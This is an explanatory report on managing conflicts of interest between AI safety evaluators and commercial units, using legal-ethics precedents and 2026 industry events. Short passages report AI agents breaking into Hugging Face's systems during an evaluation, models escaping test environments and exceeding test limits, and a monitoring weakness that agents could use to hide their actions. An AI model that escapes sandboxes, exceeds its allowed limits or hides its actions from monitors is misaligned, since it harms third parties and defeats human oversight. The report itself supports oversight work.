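# Managing conflicts of interest between safety evaluators and commercial units in AI companies

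## Who judges a model's safety, and who gains from its release

A conflict of interest arises when someone trusted to judge on others' behalf has an interest that tends to make their judgement less reliable. A doctor who chooses drugs for her patients has one if she takes fees from a drug maker. In companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), the concern is mainly with safety evaluators, the people or bodies that test a model or the developer's safeguards and report on the risk. Their reports help determine whether the company can release the model. The company's commercial units, which are responsible for product launches, users and revenue, are waiting for that release. Kumari reported in November that much of the testing still happens inside the developers (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, 2026). The same company therefore commonly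 pays the evaluator and sells the model.

### A duty to judge, and an interest that interferes

Under this definition, a person has a conflict only if they have both a duty to judge a model's safety and an interest in its release. A sales director who wants a model out before the end of the quarter has the interest, but nobody relies on her to judge whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. If she is given a vote in the release meeting, she takes on that duty and has a conflict. A tester who holds shares in the company has both from his first day. The chief executive who makes the final decision probably has a greater duty and a stronger interest than anyone else at the company.

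"Tends" refers to how such an interest usually affects people in that position, so nobody has to show that it swayed a particular tester on a particular model. The interest can be money, a promotion, or the hope of an invitation to test the next model. It can also work against release, because an evaluator whose grants depend on finding dangers has an interest in finding them.

A conflict of interest is easily confused with bias, which is a slant in the judgement itself. A biologist who has worried about engineered viruses for twenty years may overrate the danger of every model she tests, even though she gains nothing by it, while a large shareholder may judge fairly. Incompetence is a lack of skill or method, and AI evaluation suffers from that regardless of anyone's interests. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluations, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test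 if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Misconduct is an act, such as deleting a bad result. A conflict can exist without any of these, so the quality of a report does not prove whether its author had one.

Even honest testers have conflicts of interest, because safety testing involves many small decisions with no fixed answer. A tester must decide how many ways to phrase a question before concluding that the model cannot do the task, and whether a strange result is a finding or a scoring error. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes in its report on third-party assessments the problems that outside reviewers find in developers' work. Some models are sensitive to slight changes of wording that the original team never tried. Some safety arguments treat a lack of evidence of danger as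 evidence of safety, or rely on the favourable data and omit the rest. These problems can arise without anyone lying. A tester who wants the model to pass may stop looking a little sooner, and she can correct this only if she notices it in herself.

An evaluator can also disclose a conflict of interest. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests the leading models, stated in a report that its work with unreleased models and free use of computing power give it an incentive to have "a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR. METR added that it takes no other payment from them.

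### One model, from training to release

AI companies follow broadly similar release processes, though the details differ. Each person's losses from a delay mostly have to be inferred from their position in the company.

While the model is in training, the developer's own testing team examines saved copies of it, known as checkpoints. The Frontier Model Forum describes two stages. The team first assesses whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, for example by giving substantial help to someone developing biological or nuclear weapons. If it has, engineers add safeguards, and the company then assesses whether these work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In practice, the company repeats this cycle of testing and fixing. Asking for another round doesn't reduce a tester's salary, but it may reduce the value of any shares she has and annoy the colleagues whose launch she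 is delaying. The engineers who have to build the fix can miss a deadline on which their managers judge them.

Outside evaluators have usually started work shortly before a model's release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that they often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model and narrowed its assessment to fit, but then received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. So late in the schedule, each extra week of testing delays the launch, which hurts the developer. An evaluator that insists on more time risks not being invited back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, told NPR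 that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

The developer usually publishes its account of the safety evaluation in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model, and the staff who draft it work to meet the launch date. Outside evaluators may also publish reports, within limits. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company reviews and approves their reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

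An internal review group, typically senior staff from several departments, reads the results and advises the company to release the model, add safeguards first, or hold it back. When they advise against immediate release, members have to tell peers they work with on other work that the product must wait.

The chief executive or a deputy, who has the most to lose from a delay, normally decides whether to release a model. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Delay is even more damaging for a company preparing to list its shares. Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft registration to the American securities regulator, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026).

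Commercial staff can appeal a release decision more easily than safety evaluators can. A product head who loses the argument in the review group can take it to the chief executive, who also wants the revenue. A tester has to go over several managers' heads or reach a board committee, which in some companies can question or reverse the decision. An outside evaluator can appeal only to the public, and under terms like OpenAI's, the company reads the appeal before it is published. Users and bystanders cannot appeal. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that these outsiders feel the effects of AI systems most and have little means of examining or contesting them.

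### What each kind of evaluator can see, and who pays it

| Evaluator | What it can usually see | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing team | Checkpoints, training data, test logs, colleagues | The developer, in salary and often shares |
| Internal review group | Test reports and the written case for release | The developer; members often hold other posts there |
| Board committee | What management puts before it, and any report it commissions | The developer, in directors' fees |
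| Private external evaluator | A model close to release, sometimes with safeguards off; selected documents | The developer, donors, or both |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal models, code, records and some staff, within an agreed scope | The developer, or the evaluator's own funders |
| Government institute | What the developer agrees to share or the law obliges it to share | Taxpayers |

The private external evaluators are mostly small nonprofits, and their access to a model depends on the contract. For GPT-5, its flagship model of 2025, OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints and, in some fields, versions with fewer safeguards. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Some outsiders do not test the model independently, but review the developer's methods, or try out tasks from their own profession and fill in a survey. OpenAI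 offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and states that no payment depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favor the developer, but assessors can still hope for another contract. Some evaluators decline payment, but they still need the developer to give them access.

An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator who works inside the developer. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026). The two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. Testing only the finished model would probably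 not have revealed this weakness, because it was in the system around the model.

Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is part of the consulting firm Accenture, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, 2026). Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, so the evaluator has a commercial interest beyond its fee.

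Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are publicly funded, so no developer can cut off their income. But they answer to governments that want the industry to grow. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on government review of the most capable models. The order allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in a draft. According to Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited by PPC Land (2026), Trump put off signing the 90-day version after industry pushback. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order.

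### Why developers keep evaluators in-house

The best reason for a company to test its own models is that its internal teams know how the models were developed and have the equipment to test them hard. OpenAI gives the example of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. To find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it, OpenAI retrained it for harm on a large scale, which few organisations outside the big developers can do. The company ran this experiment itself and asked outsiders to review the method and results. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for declining others. The arrangement was sensible, but a review of methods cannot catch errors that emerge only when someone runs the tests, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes.

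In-house testing is also faster. An internal team can test throughout development and, as Kumari notes, find weaknesses during training, while there is still time to change the safeguards. An outside team first needs a contract and secure access, and may then need the four working weeks of the AEF-1 standard. Speed is a weaker argument for in-house testing than knowledge, though, because much of what a company loses by waiting is sales and its lead over rivals, and its interest in protecting these is what makes its judgement doubtful.

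Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators working on their premises could carry trade secrets to competitors, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The fear is reasonable, because a training method may be worth a great deal to a rival. But another Reuters source said that the information a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. A developer may therefore ask for the same redactions whether it is protecting trade secrets or hiding something.

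These reasons explain why someone has to work close to the model, but not why that person must be the developer's employee. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research accepts much of the case for proximity but concludes that outside evaluators should work inside the company. It argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, so testing the final version would miss them.

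### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

In July a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' real systems, and in August OpenAI (2026) reported two further incidents in which models exceeded the limits of tests by outside partners. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that his company would do the same; *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026) reproduces both posts. On 29 September President Trump presented a voluntary accord at the White House, signed by six technology companies, that includes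 a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Researchers quoted in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the assessors' access far narrower than Altman had promised. The same week California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026).

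## Sorting conflicts: latent or actual, temporary or permanent

To sort conflicts of interest, a company has to ask whether the interest bears on a judgement the person must make now, and whether the conflict will end by itself. For example, a tester may have applied for a job with the team whose chatbot she is evaluating this week. Her manager can give the chatbot to a colleague until the team decides whether to hire her. Reassigning the work would not solve the problem if her conflict came from owning shares in the company, because the colleague probably owns shares too and the conflict would not end with a hiring decision.

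### Two separate questions

A conflict is latent, or "potential" in many texts, when a person has an interest but does not yet have to make a judgement it could affect. It becomes actual when she has to make that judgement, often because of the work schedule rather than anything she does. For example, a tester who owns shares in the company may spend the spring writing software that no release depends on. Her conflict becomes actual on the day her manager asks her to assess a model the company wants to sell, even if she assesses it fairly.

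A temporary conflict ends at a known date or event. For example, the Space Telescope Science Institute's (STScI) *Conflicts of Interest* disqualifies a reviewer of Hubble telescope proposals who has actively co-written three or more papers with an applicant in the last three years. This conflict lapses as the papers age, without anyone having to act. A permanent conflict comes with a role or relationship and lasts until someone changes it. A product head's control of the testers' budget is permanent in this sense, even though a chief executive could end it in an afternoon.

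Companies need to know whether a conflict is latent or actual to decide how soon they have to act, and whether it is temporary or permanent to choose a kind of remedy that can work. They make mistakes when they infer one classification from the other.

A company may note a latent conflict and then forget it because "potential" sounds minor. For example, a product head might set the budget of a testing team that currently has no model to test. If a model arrives two weeks before launch, there is no time left to move the budget, and the team has to judge the product head's model while depending on the product head for money. The company needed to move the budget earlier, while the team had no model to test. A temporary conflict can last for an entire evaluation, even though "temporary" also sounds minor. Outside evaluators usually get only a short time with a model, and a job application to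 the developer can easily stay open for longer, so an evaluator who has applied would have an actual conflict throughout.

Recusal, which means stepping aside from one decision or evaluation, suits the job applicant but not the shareholder, who would have to step aside from every model that could affect the share price and would soon have nothing to test. A company can also overreact to a latent conflict. If it lets an engineer on loan from a product team do no testing at all, it loses her knowledge even on models in which that team has no stake.

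In a case that California's highest court decided in 2018, a law firm wrongly relied on a client's advance consent to future conflicts to cover one that already existed. Such consent can be valid, according to the law firm Hinshaw's *Anthony Davis Discusses Lessons from Recent Conflict of Interest Cases*, but it never covers an existing conflict that the firm has not explicitly disclosed. An AI company would make much the same mistake if it had new testers sign a general form about "potential conflicts" when some of them already had actual ones.

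### The lawyers' test before the event

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct that most American states follow. Under the ABA's *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest*, a lawyer has a conflict if acting for one client means acting directly against another, or if there is a "significant risk" that her duties to someone else, or a personal interest of her own, will materially limit what she does for the client. Safety testers mostly face the risk from a personal interest. The rule requires no proof of harm, or even of temptation. Davis and Johnston (2009), in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, write that every lawyer has a conflict from time to time, and that the profession blames only those who take on the client without dealing with it.

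Nobody has set a numerical threshold for "significant". New York Legal Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest in Malpractice Cases* places it far below 100 per cent and, in nearly all cases, above 1 per cent, but concedes that these things can't really be measured. The ABA's eighth comment on the rule is more helpful. In the version in the Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.7*, the risk is to the lawyer's ability to "consider, recommend or carry out" the right course for the client. "Consider" matters because it covers the option that never occurred to her. The same comment in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* adds that the mere possibility of later harm does not oblige a lawyer to disclose anything or seek consent. She has to weigh how likely the interests are to diverge and, if they do, whether that would materially interfere with her independent judgement or close off courses of action she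 ought to pursue for the client.

Both parts of this test are relevant to the tester who has applied for a product job. An honest report will probably be what the hiring team wants if the model is a small update that every earlier test suggests is harmless, but probably not if early results suggest the model might be able to help with a cyberattack. How much her hopes could affect the report depends on the work. She has little room to favour the team if she runs a fixed set of questions and a program scores the answers, but a great deal if she invents the attacks herself and decides when to stop. A company can therefore use Comment 8 to separate the latent conflicts it can leave alone for now from those it should deal with before the evaluation begins.

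The answer can change as facts come in. The sixth comment in *Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 1.7* gives the example of a driver and her passenger who want one lawyer to sue the person they blame for a crash. With their consent, the lawyer may at first be able to act for both. If he then finds that the driver may be at fault, the passenger may have a claim against her.

Something similar allegedly happened in Georgia, where one lawyer represented ten people accused of falsely claiming to be the state's legitimate presidential electors in 2020. In April 2023 the district attorney asked a court to remove the lawyer, claiming that some of the ten had begun accusing each other of crimes and that no consent could cure the conflict (Gerzhoy and Wynn, 2023, *Joint Representation Ethics Lessons From Ga. Electors Case*). People suspected over the same events have some reason to blame one another from the start.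 Once a few of them do, their lawyer can hardly advise one without harming another.

### The courts' test after a verdict

American criminal courts usually consider a lawyer's conflict of interest after the trial, when a convicted defendant seeks a new one. John Sullivan and two other defendants, all accused of murder, had the same lawyers. According to Quimbee's summary of *Cuyler v. Sullivan*, Sullivan's trial came first and his lawyers presented no evidence. He received a life sentence, while the other two were acquitted. Sullivan argued that his lawyers' work for the others had created a conflict and deprived him of an effective defence.

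In *Cuyler v. Sullivan* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court gave a lawyer's potential conflicts of interest more weight when the defendant objected during the trial. A defendant who did not object can overturn a conviction only by showing that an actual conflict "adversely affected his lawyer's performance". If a defendant does object, the trial judge must give him a chance to show that potential conflicts endanger a fair trial. If the judge refuses, the defendant does not have to prove later that a conflict affected his lawyer's performance.

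The U.S. Supreme Court applied its test strictly in *Mickens v. Taylor* (2002). A Virginia jury had sentenced Walter Mickens to death for murdering Timothy Hall. Capone recounts in *Facilitating fairness* that Mickens's court-appointed lawyer had recently represented Hall in juvenile court on assault and weapons charges. The Court still upheld the decision against Mickens. It defined an actual conflict as one that affected the lawyer's performance, "as opposed to a mere theoretical division of loyalties". A defendant has to show that effect even if the trial judge neglected a duty to look into the conflict, according to the summary in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2002).

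*Off the Beaten Path*, an analysis of the ruling, argues that the majority abandoned a rational framework the Court had already built. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided to apply the *Cuyler* test only to lawyers who represent several clients. For other conflicts, including a lawyer's own financial interests, it chose the ordinary test for inadequate counsel. That test is even harder to meet, because the defendant must also show a reasonable probability that the result would otherwise have been different. Financial interests, the kind of conflict most like a tester's shares, are therefore harder grounds for overturning a verdict in that court than representing several clients.

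The preventive rule and the courts' rule differ partly because a mistake does less harm before trial than after a verdict. Replacing a lawyer before trial takes some time and money. Overturning a verdict means trying the case again years later, with witnesses who may have forgotten or died, and perhaps freeing a murderer. If a possible conflict were enough to overturn a verdict, many convicted people who had shared a lawyer could demand a new trial.

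The other reason is that influence is hard to prove. McMunigal (2002), in *Comment*, distinguishes rules that punish harm from rules that keep lawyers out of risky situations. He thinks rules about risk are justified where the danger is significant and the harm is difficult to prove, and that conflicts of interest meet both conditions. Lawyers weigh many factors in their heads that nobody can measure. One of his examples is the rule that a lawyer may not draft a will in which a client, other than a relative, leaves the lawyer a substantial gift. By the time anyone suspects undue influence, the client, who would be the best witness, is dead. McMunigal accepts that such rules also restrict lawyers who would have behaved well, and regards this as an unavoidable drawback of any rule about risk.

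Lawyers are therefore subject to both standards at once. The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *Beyond Discipline* points out that a lawyer can break the ethics rules on conflicts without being liable for malpractice, because a malpractice claim requires actual harm to the client.

An AI company deciding who may test a model should use the preventive standard, because influence is at least as hard to prove in model testing as in court. Test logs record the attacks a tester tried but not the ones she considered and dropped, just as a trial transcript doesn't record the defence that Sullivan's lawyers might have put on. A company that defends a tester's shareholding by saying it found no sign of an effect on her report is applying the courts' standard before the event, when it should be assessing risk. The courts' question is more useful when the company has to decide whether to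 repeat a finished evaluation. Even then, the company should require much less proof than the Supreme Court did in *Mickens*, because repeating two weeks of tests is much less work than retrying a murder case.

### Different meanings of "actual", "potential" and "apparent"

The philosopher Michael Davis uses "actual" differently from the Supreme Court. He calls a conflict potential if someone has the interest but does not yet have to make the judgement, and actual once she has to, whether or not the interest sways her. The definitions of latent and actual conflicts here follow his.

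Davis, in *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, discusses an engineering professor whose university wants him on a committee that awards research grants, although he plans to apply for one. The professor would leave the room whenever his own proposal came up, but Davis doesn't think this is enough, because the professor would still be judging his rivals' proposals for the same money. He might mark them down without noticing or mark them up in an effort to be fair, and even he could not know which. His conflict would be latent when he joined the committee and actual when he opened the first rival proposal. Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, starts from Davis but defines a conflict, in the broadest terms, as a threat to good judgement.

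McMunigal (1992), in *Rethinking Attorney Conflict of Interest Doctrine*, blames much of the confusion in lawyers' conflict rules on a failure to state clearly which questions the rules are meant to answer. He found that some rules depend on whether the client's representation suffered, some on the risk that it will, and some on how the arrangement looks. Davis and Johnston retell his example of a defence lawyer who signs a book deal about a sensational case and later advises her client to refuse a very good plea offer, when a trial would sell more books. Lawyers call both the deal and the advice a conflict of interest, although the deal creates a risk and the advice causes harm. McMunigal would keep the term for the risk and handle the bad advice under other rules. He thinks the distinction between actual and potential conflicts would then have little practical use.

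He is right about the distinction as the Supreme Court draws it, because the Court uses "actual" to mean that the harm has happened. His argument is weaker against Davis's version. The lawyer has to choose between her client and her book when the plea offer comes, and someone who foresees this can find the client another lawyer first. But timing hardly matters for the worst conflicts. The ABA's rules forbid a lawyer to negotiate such a book deal even if the client consents.

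Medical ethics has had a similar argument. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* objects to policies that contrast "actual" with "perceived" conflicts, because readers may conclude that no conflict exists until a doctor puts her own gain first. By then she may be guilty of something else, such as malpractice or taking kickbacks. WPI's *Conflict of Interest*, a guide to research ethics, cites a similar view from P. J. Friedman, who holds that the conflict in these cases already exists and only the damage to objectivity is potential. The American Office of Research Integrity's *Foundation Text* applies "actual, apparent, or potential" to the abuse of people's trust. These views don't rule out Davis's distinction, which concerns when a judgement is due.

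The 2003 guidelines for public officials from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, define a potential conflict much as Davis does, as a private interest that would conflict with duties the official may take on later. They add the apparent conflict, where an official's private interests seem able to influence her work improperly but are not. An AI evaluator would have an apparent conflict if a newspaper reported that she owned shares in the developer when she had sold them all a year earlier. Since Davis describes an appearance as something that more information would dispel, the evaluator could publish the record of the sale. If she can't do so before the report does damage, he would count that damage as a reason for her to decline the work.

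Under other definitions, an apparent conflict can also be real. British Columbia's law on legislators, read out at a Canadian parliamentary hearing and transcribed on openparliament.ca, covers any case in which a reasonably well-informed person could properly believe that a private interest "must have" affected the member's work. According to the legal handbook chapter *Conflicts of Interest*, some American courts have gone further and disqualified lawyers over a significant potential conflict to "dispel any appearance of impropriety", even though the current rule is about actual conflicts. The National Academies worry that using the idea of appearances loosely lets uninformed or hostile people accuse anyone. Companies can reduce that risk by adopting British Columbia's test of a well-informed observer and the OECD's narrower definition, under which "apparent" refers only to a conflict that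 turns out not to exist.

### Six cases in an AI company

| Case | Latent while | Becomes actual when | Ends by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested company stock, which an employee receives only if she stays | She works on research or tools that no release depends on | She has to test, or advise on, a model whose release could move the share price | No: when the stock vests she owns it, and more may follow |
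| Pending application to a product team | She tests only models in which that team has no stake | The team's model reaches her before its hiring decision | Yes, if she is turned down or withdraws; if she gets the job, it lasts until she leaves testing |
| Secondment (a temporary loan) from a product team | She tests models that don't affect her home team | She has to judge her home team's product, or an internal rival to it | Yes, when she goes back |
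| Evaluator testing a safeguard she built | Nobody has asked her to assess it | She starts to design, run or score a test of it | No, but it covers only that safeguard |
| External firm bidding for the developer's other work | It has no evaluation for the developer in hand | It plans, runs or reports on an evaluation while the developer considers the bid | Yes, if it loses; if it wins, it gains a client to keep |
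| Team whose budget the product head sets | None of the product head's models is under review | It starts testing one, or must advise on its release | No: someone has to move the budget |

A conflict from stock is easy to misclassify as temporary because the shares have a vesting date. An employee whose shares vest in March owns them outright in April and still gains if the price rises. The National Academies give a comparable example of a researcher with a stake in a small biotechnology company whose value may depend on the clinical trial she is running. At a company that sells little except its AI models, a tester's stock conflict will be actual for most of her working year, whatever the size of her holding.

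An evaluator who has applied to join the product team and an engineer seconded from that team both have temporary conflicts, but the engineer's is probably stronger. She knows which manager will decide her next pay rise, and she may think about him more as her return approaches. If she helped build the model before she moved, she also has a conflict over her own work that will outlast the secondment.

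An evaluator testing a safeguard she built may have a conflict that doesn't involve money. Davis observes that people tend to favour their own work, often without meaning to, and that someone aware of this may overcorrect. The evaluator might therefore pass a weak safeguard or fail a sound one. Although this conflict is permanent, the company can easily avoid it by asking a colleague to run the test. The evaluator can still explain how the safeguard works. The National Academies allow something similar, as an exception, for a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery and whose help may be needed to use it safely in an early trial.

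The bidding firm's conflict has a close precedent in accounting. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, the big accounting firms sold consulting to the companies they audited, and Davis and Johnston report that this work brought in far more than the audit fees. Auditors became reluctant to upset clients who paid them so well for consulting. A single bid may be over in a month, but a firm that always hopes for the next contract has a permanent conflict, even when it has no bid open. An evaluator also has a permanent conflict if its parent company already does business with the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic.

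When the product head sets the budget, the conflict affects the whole team at once, so no member can solve it by handing the work to another. It also becomes actual again with each new model he wants to launch. To assess how serious a conflict is, the National Academies judge the likelihood of undue influence by the value of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's freedom to make decisions. They then consider how much harm a distorted judgement could do and whether anyone independent will review it. A product head who can cut the team's funding next quarter is more worrying than one who approves a sum the board has fixed for three years. A team that decides for itself which dangers to look for is more exposed to his influence than one running a set list of tests that outsiders will repeat.

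## Choosing a response: disclosure, waiver, screening or withdrawal

When an evaluator has a conflict of interest, the company can disclose it and let her carry on. It can seek a waiver, which is informed consent from the party the conflict rule protects. It can screen her, which means barring her from the work, the files and the discussions while her colleagues continue. It can also recuse her from one evaluation or end her role (withdrawal). American lawyers have detailed rules on when each response is enough. Most of these rules suit AI evaluation fairly well, but the waiver rule depends on a client who can agree or refuse, and the public has no such choice about an evaluator.

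### What a client can agree to

The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest Current Clients* (2023) lets a lawyer with a conflict continue if she reasonably believes she can represent each affected client competently and diligently, the law does not prohibit it, and she is not representing one client in a claim against another in the same case. Each affected client must also give informed consent, confirmed in writing. Under Rule 1.0(e), consent is informed only if the lawyer has adequately explained the material risks and the reasonably available alternatives. An evaluator who wrote "I own some company stock" on a form would fall well short of this standard. She would have to explain which of her tests depend on her own judgement, what she stands to gain from a good result, and who else could do the work.

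A lawyer must decide whether she can represent a client properly before she asks the client to waive a conflict. New Hampshire's ethics committee adds that a court can review her decision later, and cites *Fiandaca v. Cunningham* (1987). In that case, a legal-aid group represented women prisoners who wanted better facilities from the state. The state offered a building on the grounds of an institution for people with intellectual disabilities, whose residents the group also represented. The lawyers turned the offer down, and a federal appeals court held that the trial judge should have disqualified them.

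Consent can't resolve some conflicts. Gerzhoy and Wynn report that all ten of the accused Georgia electors had consented in writing to share a lawyer, but argue that no number of waivers could have cured the conflict once one elector made a claim against another. An AI company faces a similar conflict when a tester will run a new product's sales team if the product launches. Nobody could reasonably believe that she would judge the product as well as someone without that prospect, so the company shouldn't ask anyone to waive the conflict.

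Clients sometimes consent to conflicts that have not yet arisen. Under the ABA's comments on Rule 1.7, whether this advance consent is effective depends on how well the client understood the risks. A general, open-ended waiver usually fails, but it is more likely to be effective if the client is experienced, took separate legal advice and agreed only to conflicts in unrelated matters. Advance consent never covers a conflict that turns out to be one clients cannot waive. A client can also revoke consent and dismiss the lawyer at any time. Whether the lawyer can then continue to represent the other client depends on the circumstances, including why the first client revoked consent and what the other client reasonably expected.

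AI companies could make waivers specific and revocable. A waiver for an engineer on loan from a product team would name the team, the tests and the date she returns to it. Whoever granted the waiver could revoke it if early results suggested the model was more dangerous than expected, because her home team would then have much more to lose from an honest report.

### Old jobs, colleagues and former officials

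Under Rule 1.9, a lawyer must keep a former client's confidences and cannot represent someone against that client in the same or a substantially related matter without the client's written consent. Current clients have wider protection. Seminar materials from ICSC, a trade association for shopping centres, quote the comment that bars a lawyer from acting against a current client without consent even in a wholly unrelated matter. The "substantially related" test is a sensible way to treat evaluators' previous work. An engineer who built a model's safeguards should not evaluate that model or a new version that reuses most of them, but she could test a model with different safeguards.

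Under Rule 1.10, one lawyer's conflict ordinarily bars everyone else in her firm. One exception is for a personal interest that is unlikely to affect her colleagues' work. Another is for a conflict she brings from a previous firm, if the new firm screens her in time, gives her no share of the fee and notifies the former client. According to the ABA's comments, the first exception doesn't apply if, for example, a lawyer owns the opposing company and his colleagues might hold back out of loyalty to him. By the same reasoning, a junior tester's job application needn't stop her colleagues from testing the model. An application from the head of testing is different, because anyone who replaces him on the evaluation still reports to him and knows what he is hoping for.

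Rule 1.11 covers lawyers who move between government and private practice. A former government lawyer cannot take on a client in a matter she worked on personally and substantially unless the agency consents. Her new firm can take on the client if it screens her, gives her no part of the fee and promptly notifies the agency in writing. A stricter rule would make it hard for governments to recruit lawyers, who would fear for their later careers. AI evaluation has a similar recruitment problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that assessors who come from AI companies may still hold shares they cannot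 yet sell, and that others may later take jobs at companies they evaluated.

Rule 1.11 also forbids a serving government lawyer from negotiating for a job with a party to a matter she is working on personally and substantially, even if she discloses the talks. This is probably the closest legal precedent for a tester who applies to the team whose model she is testing.

A screen has to start as soon as the company learns of the conflict, because it can't undo what the tester has already told her colleagues. It also has to cover informal contact as well as files. The ABA's definition requires a law firm to impose the screen in time and to use procedures that are reasonably adequate in the circumstances. An AI company would need to remove the tester from the evaluation's chat channels, dashboards and meetings, block her access to the test logs, and tell her colleagues not to discuss the model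 with her, even in casual conversation.

### Withdrawal, and conflicts that arrive by accident

Rule 1.16 requires a lawyer to withdraw if continuing would break the law or the ethics rules, if her health materially impairs her work, or if the client dismisses her. It permits her to withdraw in several other cases, such as when leaving would not materially harm the client. A court can still order her to stay. If she leaves, she must give reasonable notice, allow the client time to find another lawyer, and hand over the client's papers. An evaluator who withdraws two days before a report is due has similar duties, because a dangerous model that nobody tests is worse for the public than one tested by someone with a conflict.

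Former clients have narrower protection than current ones, which gives a lawyer a reason to drop a small client so that she can act against it for a larger one. American courts generally prevent this by treating the dropped client as a current one, under what lawyers call the "hot potato" rule. An evaluation firm might try something similar by ending its testing contract with a developer in March and bidding for the developer's consulting work in April. If it was already planning the bid while it tested, it had a conflict of interest when it produced the March results, even though the contracts did not overlap.

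Courts are more lenient when later events create the conflict. The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who is suing a company for one client when another of her clients buys that company. Depending on the circumstances, she may be able to stop representing one client and keep the other. The District of Columbia's version of Rule 1.7 lets her keep both if she couldn't reasonably have foreseen the conflict at the outset. That exception covers only the conflict between the clients' positions, so it doesn't apply if the conflict may also impair her work for either client, or if her own interests may affect her professional judgement.

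The same limit makes sense for evaluators. Suppose a developer buys the start-up that employs a tester's husband, and his shares become shares in the developer. She has done nothing wrong, so the company has no reason to discipline her or cut her pay, and it can allow a little more time for the handover. But her financial interest in the release is as strong as if she had bought the shares herself, so the company should still take her off the evaluation.

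Someone can also create a conflict deliberately. In *Fiandaca*, the state chose a building that set the lawyers' two groups of clients against each other. A product head could get rid of a strict tester by offering her a job, if company policy removes anyone who receives an offer from the evaluation. Companies should therefore forbid product teams from approaching testers about jobs while they are working on the team's models. A tester who reports an unsolicited offer and turns it down should normally stay on the evaluation, with a colleague checking her later work.

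### Who can waive an evaluator's conflict

A client can waive a lawyer's conflict of interest because the client bears most of the risk. A developer also relies on its evaluators and can accept a risk to its own interests. But Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluations should also serve the organisations that adopt AI tools, the communities those tools affect and the wider public, and the developer cannot consent on their behalf. Because the developer also gains from a report that is too favourable, it should not be able to waive the conflict alone.

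A board committee is the nearest alternative. It can read confidential test plans and answer within a day or two, but its members owe their duties mainly to the company and see what management chooses to show them. A committee without product executives could reasonably handle small conflicts, such as a tester's friendship with someone on the product team. Its decisions on financial conflicts would be less convincing, because the directors may own shares too.

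A regulator has a better claim to speak for the public, and Rule 1.11 offers a precedent by letting a government agency consent to a former official's conflict. But it is hard to find a regulator with the staff and authority to rule on an individual tester in the two weeks before a release. Kalkar and colleagues propose an oversight body, governmental or not, that would approve evaluation organisations and periodically review how they control conflicts, but would not conduct evaluations itself. Such a body could also rule on waivers, at least for external evaluators, and publish general rules that settle common cases in advance.

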